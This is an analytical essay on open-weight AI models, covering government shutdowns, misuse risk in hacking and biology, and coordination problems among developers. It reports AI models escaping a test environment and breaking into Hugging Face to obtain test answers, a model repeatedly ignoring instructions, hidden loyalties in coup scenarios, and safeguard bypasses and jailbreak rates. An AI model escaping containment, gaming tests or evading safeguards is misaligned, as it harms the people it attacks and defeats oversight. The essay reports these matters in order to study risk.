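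Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) think openness allows independent oversight and brings in startups and researchers, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench themselves. They think sorting AI systems into "open" and "closed" hides these differences. Scott is more pessimistic and thinks the two letters of July 2026 lead to the same outcome, in which open models would spread AI through the whole economy while the few companies at the frontier helped to define its dangers and write the rules.

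Powerful institutions can download open-weight models too. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages can run one on its own machines, where no supplier can see the requests or close the account. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned users from ChatGPT, apparently in China, who were working on a tool to monitor posts about China on social media in Western countries. OpenAI thought the tool ran partly on Llama, a model from its competitor Meta. Meta had no way to withdraw the users' access to Llama.

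Employers can do the same thing on a smaller scale by having a model read everything their staff write. Reading millions of messages used to take thousands of people, and the cost of paying them limited surveillance. Cheap models remove much of that limit, and giving the people being watched the same model doesn't restore it. Closed models can do this work too, and the companies that run them may be willing to sell it, but where a company would refuse, published weights remove the need for its consent.

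The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for some relationships than for others. Published weights reduce a model company's power over its customers, including governments and other companies, but they do little to reduce a government's power over its citizens or an employer's power over its staff, and may increase it.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The argument came closest to a real test in June 2026, when the US government caused two of the most capable closed models to become unavailable overnight.

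| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to its subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
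| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the government learned of this, it issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

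Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, though the company's older models could still be used.

The episode strongly supports the second premise. A single order removed a leading model from customers around the world, who had no say in it. The government controlled access to the model as much as the company did. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

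Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in response, since training a model takes far longer than a day. But the unusual Saturday launch may have been deliberate, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* suggests that Z.ai wanted to exploit discontent with Anthropic. Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone who downloaded them could keep using them whatever the American or Chinese government decided.

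GLM-5.2 could plausibly replace Fable 5 for some work, especially programming. Interconnects called it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in coding tools, a standard that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 204 days earlier. Willison found that it ranked second to Fable 5 on one public ranking of web-development work.

It was a poorer substitute elsewhere. GLM-5.2 couldn't read images, and it trailed on ordinary office work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives results from a test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Fable 5 had a rating of 1,587, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2 had 1,266. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, and the usual formula turns the gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 into an expected share of wins:

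1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−321/400)) ≈ 0.86

Fable 5 would thus beat GLM-5.2 in about 86% of direct comparisons, and Opus 4.8 would beat it in about 63%. For office work, the best replacement still available to Anthropic's customers was Opus 4.8, another closed model from the same company. This limits what the episode can prove about open models, because almost everyone had an alternative to them. GLM-5.2 would have mattered much more if the government had restricted every strong American model at once.

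There is also no evidence that any open model replaced Mythos 5 at cybersecurity. Anthropic did find that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Amazon's report described Fable 5 finding, and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if the tests were sound, the order withdrew a capability that anyone could already get by downloading Kimi K2.7. The tests don't show that Kimi K2.7 could do the harder work for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.

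Open models also don't seem to have led the government to lift the ban. Interconnects argued at the time that the ban was giving GLM-5.2 a chance to take business from American companies, and officials may have worried about that. But the ban ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers and a share of computing power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. The version of Fable 5 that customers got back blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

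GLM-5.2's independence has limits. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained it entirely on Huawei chips, which would put it beyond the reach of American chip controls. That is hard to reconcile with the later report that losing American chips rented abroad could delay the company's next large model. GLM-5.2 is also so large that most users need a host to run it. The US government couldn't erase the downloaded copies, but it could try to stop American companies from hosting the model, and according to Interconnects, it might one day declare a Chinese open-weight model unsafe for the public.

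### If a small group tried to seize power

The argument from power matters most in the extreme case, where a few people use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI more capable than humans could make a coup easier, and published weights would affect each differently.

First, leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it fails if enough of them refuse. A leader with obedient AI systems in their place would no longer have to persuade anyone. Publishing a model's weights does not restore those people's power to refuse. It could even help the leader, who could use the weights to train away the model's refusals, whereas an independent company might decline to supply a model for a coup. If the company is part of the plot, keeping the model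 closed offers no protection.

The second danger Davidson and colleagues describe is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could train a model to behave normally in tests and serve that person later, perhaps after the army had installed it in its weapons. Published weights would help, since outsiders could examine the model without the developer's permission, and researchers have had some success at finding behaviour deliberately hidden in open models. But they have no method that reliably finds every hidden loyalty, and the army might use a different version from the one they examined. A popular open model could also spread the problem, because a loyalty hidden in the original might survive in many of the versions other people make from it.

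Howard's argument most directly addresses the remaining danger, exclusive access. A few officials or executives might be the only people with AI that far exceeds humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. If everyone could download an equally capable model, people outside that group could look for the same weaknesses and prepare defences.

The timing is unfavourable, though, because a group planning a coup wouldn't publish its own model, and the public would have to wait for another developer to catch up. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If a company kept a model to itself for that long, and an open model followed four to eight months after release, insiders would have sole use of that capability for 11 to 15 months. GPT-4 is one old example, and many companies now release models sooner. But a group planning a coup would have strong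 reason to delay, and if AI were speeding up AI research, the group's lead could grow during those months. It would still have more chips after the open model arrived.

Wide access could still make an attempt to seize power less likely. Howard argued that when a few organisations control AI, they attract people who want power. Control of one company is less tempting if several others have nearly the same model. However, this deterrent comes from having several capable developers, which does not require them to publish their weights.

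Davidson and colleagues propose more targeted measures. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee the projects and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A legislature or an auditor with early access to the frontier model, and enough computing power to use it, would be better placed to notice a plot than a million people with an older model at home.

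These safeguards work only if whoever controls the AI cooperates, and a president or chief executive planning a coup could stop cooperating. The June shutdown took place within hours of a single letter. An opposition party that had already put GLM-5.2 on its own server could still use it after a similar shutdown, unless the government also took the server or cut off its electricity.

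## Whether open release increases misuse, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Openly released weights are as hard to take away from a ransomware gang as from an opposition party that could keep using them after a shutdown. That alone doesn't determine how much harm an open release causes, since criminals already had other tools and their targets can download the model too.

### What a release adds

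Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. If a model explains how to pick a lock and a library book explains it equally well, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming its answer looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). One of the threats they considered was fake sexual images of real people, and the test works roughly like this:

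1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and how. Here, somebody uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate or a celebrity without their consent.
2. Establish how large the risk was without open models. Photo-editing software already made such pictures possible, but each one took time and skill.
3. Examine the defences that already existed. Some countries had outlawed sharing these images, and websites removed some of them after complaints.
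4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Most closed image generators block such requests, while people can run and adapt open ones in private.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the addition. Software that detects fakes helps little, because a picture can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Nobody knows how many pictures people make and never post, and the comparison assumes that closed services keep blocking these requests.

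Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk here, and later evidence supports their conclusion. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for imitating particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Many of the variants were small add-ons of the kind hobbyists use to teach an image generator a style. The assumption about closed services has weaker support. In January 2026, xAI's Grok, a closed service, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, though xAI could restrict it once the public objected.

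The same paper rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low because there was no evidence that attackers were using language models successfully for this. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is no longer a safe assumption.

The test result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If each release raises a risk by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changes little, but after five releases the risk has grown by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Comparing a new model only with last month's open model misses this cumulative growth, so a useful assessment also compares it with a fixed baseline.

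### Lost safeguards and accidents

People who hold a model's weights can train its safeguards away, or weaken them by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that Meta's Llama 2 7B assistant carried out rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's own service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

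Closed models are therefore vulnerable to this kind of accident too, but OpenAI keeps the altered model on its own machines, where the company can test it and refuse to run it. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model to write better dialogue may never check whether it still refuses dangerous requests, and the people who download the result may not check either.

Repairs spread poorly for the same reason. A corrected Qwen model, for example, would not fix the derivatives people had already made from the faulty one. Each derivative's developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, and many have probably moved on to other projects.

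Accidents matter more when a model acts as an agent with access to email and files. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes tests in which an attacker hid instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. CAISI tested the weights as Z.ai published them, so these results are weak evidence about altered versions.

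Its successor, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). When someone runs such a model at home, no developer is watching for this behaviour. But the most serious AI accident of July 2026 showed that a developer's supervision can also fail.

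### How far open models lag in hacking

Testers have measured the risk most thoroughly for hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It describes two kinds of test.

The first kind consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner, and 8 suit an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

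The other tests use simulated computer networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model could process up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on separate tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of one network run |
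|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | $1.19 |

AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the corporate attack and then stalled. The tests can't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

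A run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, which would pay for roughly 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra runs help an attacker only if repeated attempts eventually succeed, not if the model always gets stuck at the same point. The comparison is simpler for tasks that both models solved every time, which cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 each with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models elsewhere.

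The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best. Safeguards had little effect, as DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks but usually did them when asked again.

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, placing it level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and partial progress counts. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% when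 CAISI tested it later. The best open-weight score had risen by half within about six weeks, but it was still below the scores of closed models that customers could already use.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack for no stated reason. Deciding which requests to refuse is hard for closed models too, because professional security testers and criminals ask for much of the same work.

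Other estimates fall within or close to AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 in October. This higher figure casts doubt on the idea that the lag is steadily disappearing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that open models fell further behind after July, because Epoch combines different tests.

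### The lag as preparation time

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before criminals can download something similar. How much they benefit depends on how quickly they act. Suppose a supplier of hospital software gets access to a new closed model a month after its release and takes another month to find and repair flaws with it. If hospitals then take three months to install the update, they are protected five months after the model's release. With a lag of seven months, they finish two months early, but with a lag of four months, they are exposed for a month.

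A developer can lengthen this period by giving defenders access before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Governments can shorten the period, as happened when the US restrictions of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and defenders lost access to both models for at least two weeks.

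Defenders have two reasons not to count on a head start of a fixed number of months. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. The open models it tested in July had matched only earlier systems, and it didn't predict how long open models would take to make the same jump. Attackers can also use closed models in the meantime if they get around the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

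### GLM-5.3 and the argument over it

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and let selected security partners use it before publishing the weights. The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models on ExploitBench.

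Finding flaws is useful for defence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. As Baptista and Chen report, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. This is a fair point about Glasswing, since a volunteer who maintains important software may not be on any list of trusted partners.

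Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it accepted that the release could also help defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

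Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Within about four months, an open-weight model had therefore matched, on this test, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

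Anthropic has a commercial reason to make open models look dangerous. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the warning as part of a wider dispute between Amodei and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. But organisations without Anthropic's commercial interest also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other open model the company had tested, though it trailed the leading closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

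Nathan Lambert gave a more substantial reply. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The absence of known attacks is some evidence that GLM-5.3 has not made hacking dramatically easier for everyone, since that might have caused a visible rise in break-ins even if no one could name the tool behind them. But a month is a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to adopt a new model and victims often discover break-ins late. Misuse of open models is also harder to detect. Anthropic could see the requests in the espionage campaign of 2025, whereas Z.ai cannot see what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

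### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face was one victim in that position, and its case became the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. In mid-July 2026, its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected an intruder in its production systems. The intruder, an AI agent, had entered through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a record of more than 17,000 events that staff then had to analyze.

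They first sent this material to leading closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and an automatic filter couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the logs left the company.

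Hugging Face didn't know what had attacked it when it published its account. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own closed models. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking tasks, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity.

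No open-weight model took part in the attack, so the incident doesn't support the claim that open release increases misuse. It shows that refusals can hurt defenders at a critical moment, and that an open model can be good enough for serious defensive work even when it is months behind the frontier. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before they need it, but said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on closed services.

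A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether defenders in general gain as much as attackers. Hugging Face is also an unusual defender because it has expert staff and powerful hardware, and its business is hosting open models. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on most single computers. A commenter on the disclosure suggested that four of NVIDIA's Spark desktop computers would be enough, which a medium-sized company could afford, but someone there would still have to know how to use them in an emergency.

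Blocked defenders also have an alternative to open weights. OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on vetted security teams. This kind of access works if the vetting happens before the attack, but the defender must still send sensitive logs to another company, which can refuse an applicant or withdraw access later.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded more broadly that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a reply from Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who considers this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. Delangue's claim is more convincing for defences that one company can supply to many others, such as an improved spam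 filter, than for those that require every organisation to repair its own systems.

### The gap between a fix and its delivery

In October, Epoch AI published an experiment on the speed of repair. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in their code before it reaches users in an update. During this interval, called the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to learn what is wrong with the version people are still running. Working that out used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time.

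*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and it produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing to develop, and the fastest took 12 hours.

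The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Including early trials and building a realistic test environment, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, or at least $16,700 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would also have some of these costs, but could spread them over many targets. The recent attacks also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version, so the same approach should now be harder.

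The researchers spent about the same amount again on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues warn that a better setup or a stronger open model might succeed. None of the companies whose services they used to run GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, but said their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

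Closed models had shown this ability earlier. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built working attacks from eight. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes without the source code. The two studies used different goals and conditions, so their success rates aren't comparable. But only Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview in April, and by October anyone could download a model that did related work. For this threat, the marginal risk of an open release looks substantial.

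The experiment also shows a problem with relying on early access to give defenders time to prepare. Defenders who find thousands of flaws must then publish thousands of fixes, and attackers can learn from each fix how to exploit devices that haven't installed it. Someone who updates Firefox within a day benefits from this work, but the owner of an old device that no longer gets updates may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

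Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and shorten the wait for updates. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which still leaves several days for an attack that takes 12 hours to build. Large software companies can probably close most of this gap, but that will be much harder for a hospital that has to test each update before installing it.

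### Biology

Defence is slower still in biology, as Amodei argued in a statement that Anthropic published at the end of July 2026. He was responding to the open letter in which NVIDIA, Microsoft and others had claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to put in place.

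The COVID-19 vaccines illustrate the difference in speed. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials and the construction of production lines, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. A better AI model could shorten the design stage, but it would do much less to speed up testing, manufacturing and distribution.

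Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and did not ask for a ban on open models. He pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals. He said his main worry was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not they published it. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His statement contains no test results on biology, though he said tests should settle the matter.

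Some early tests didn't measure marginal risk. They showed that a model would give dangerous biological information but didn't compare it with what people could find through a search engine. A study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at the research organisation RAND made this comparison by having teams plan a hypothetical biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the models in that study are now very old.

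Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger model as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models. These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights.

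This test is better than checking whether a model refuses, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. But its results stop being reassuring once open models become more capable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already put in its high-risk category for biology as a precaution. Similar overall capability doesn't prove similar ability in biology, but it means that nobody can rely on the gpt-oss results to judge the open models of 2026.

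Public testing of those newer models has been narrower. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone in a laboratory.

Closed models provide some evidence on both of those points. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains practical questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions matched to their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Models at that level can clearly provide a lot of information that would be useful in a laboratory.

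That knowledge may not be enough for a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks attempting harmless tasks similar to those involved in making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

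The trial supports those who doubt that a chatbot can replace practical skill. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid attention and want to cause a pandemic that could kill their own friends and family. Yet models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and an attacker may be a trained biologist who needs help with only one or two difficult steps. The absence of attacks so far is also weaker evidence here than in hacking. Companies face attempted break-ins every day, so an increase would eventually show up in the data, whereas a biological attack might happen only once and kill millions.

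Some of the best defences work whichever side has the better model. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, hospitals can stock protective equipment, and governments can monitor sewage for new diseases. These measures would protect against misuse of both open and closed models, but they will take years to build up.

### How the answer differs by domain

The case against open release is clearest for fake sexual images. Open image generators have made it easier to commit this abuse on a large scale, and victims gain nothing from being able to download the same model. The harm to each victim is serious, but it doesn't threaten society as a whole, and the models used to make the images have been public for years. Restricting new frontier language models would do little to reduce this abuse.

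Open models help both attackers and defenders in hacking, but the benefits and harms fall on different people. Companies with security staff, current software and automatic updates can use open models to find their own flaws, and they avoid being locked out in an emergency. Organisations that update slowly face attackers who can now do much more for $1,000 than they could a year ago. I think GLM-5.3 has increased the risk for these organisations, although there is no public evidence yet of how much damage has followed. Over several years, cheaper ways of finding flaws could favour defence, because a repaired flaw stays repaired in every copy that gets the update. The next year or two look more dangerous because old software still has many flaws left to find.

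Biology is the domain with the least evidence and the greatest potential harm. No public test has shown that an open model would enable someone to carry out a biological attack they couldn't otherwise manage. But defenders can't stop a new disease with an update the following week, as they can fix a flaw in Firefox, and a developer that misjudged a model couldn't recall it after release. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model that is highly capable in biology than one that is good at finding software flaws.

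## Whether many independent developers make restraint harder

Besides misuse, open development could create a risk that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to cause harm. Suppose researchers found that one way of building AI, such as letting models design their own successors with little human checking, was too dangerous to continue. Two companies might agree to stop, but if 20 developers in ten countries could do the same work, one of them might carry on, and the rest might then feel they had to follow.

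The most common worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. A slowdown would give researchers more time to prevent this.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who all want the best for society can still end up taking a risk that most of them oppose. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some will overestimate its value while others underestimate it. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic person may still take it, even if everyone else decides against it.

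In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Another of the paper's examples is closer to open weights. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, though they accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb. They believed secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and supporters of open weights make much the same argument about AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues don't say whether the magazine was wrong.

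The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that one developer wrongly judges a dangerous release to be safe. If N developers judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases the model is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 20 developers and a 5% chance of error for each, this gives

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If 20 developers independently decide whether to release a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of correctly withholding it, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one will release it. Published weights can't be recalled, so the developers who judged correctly can't undo the mistake.

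The same arithmetic applies to an agreement that works only if everyone joins. If each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of joining a slowdown, the chance that all of them do is 36%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, since any one member can block the plan, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto.

### When developers differ or make the same mistakes

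The 64% figure assumes that all 20 developers are equally capable and careful, and that they make mistakes independently. Changing these assumptions changes the figure a great deal.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one developer releases the model |
|---|---|
| 20 developers with independent errors | 64% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a shared mistake | 42% |
| Five groups of four, with each group always agreeing | 23% |
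| All 20 always agree | 5% |
| Only four developers can build the model | 19% |
| 19 developers have a 2% chance of error and one has 62% | 74% |

AI developers read the same papers, use many of the same tests and often build on the same base models, so some of their mistakes will coincide. The 42% figure comes from splitting each developer's 5% risk in two. There is a 2.5% chance of a mistake that catches everyone at once, and otherwise each developer has about a 2.6% chance of making its own:

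0.025 + 0.975 × (1 − 0.9744^20) ≈ 0.42

Shared mistakes make a bad release less likely overall, but when one happens, no developer is left to warn the others.

The calculation should include only developers who can build the dangerous model. If building it requires a frontier training run, the number of such developers is closer to four than to 20, and none of them are hobbyists.

Differences in caution, by contrast, raise the chance of release. In the last row of the table, the average risk is still 5%, but one reckless developer accounts for most of it. Removing the 19 careful developers would lower the chance of release only from 74% to 62%. A policy that reduces the number of developers may therefore achieve little unless it affects the least careful one.

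Developers who understand the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a developer working alone should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two developers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, about one. This works only if they all care about the common good and have a rough idea of how many others face the same choice. AI companies also want customers, whom they may lose if they wait while rivals release.

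Having many independent developers also makes it less likely that a beneficial release will be withheld. A single cautious developer might wrongly hold it back, but 20 developers would almost never all do so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action usually helps society. That may be true of most inventions, but it is a weak guide to rare actions that cause irreversible harm.

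### Openness and the leader's margin

In 2017, when OpenAI was new and had promised to work openly, Bostrom returned to the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argues that sharing code and research would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

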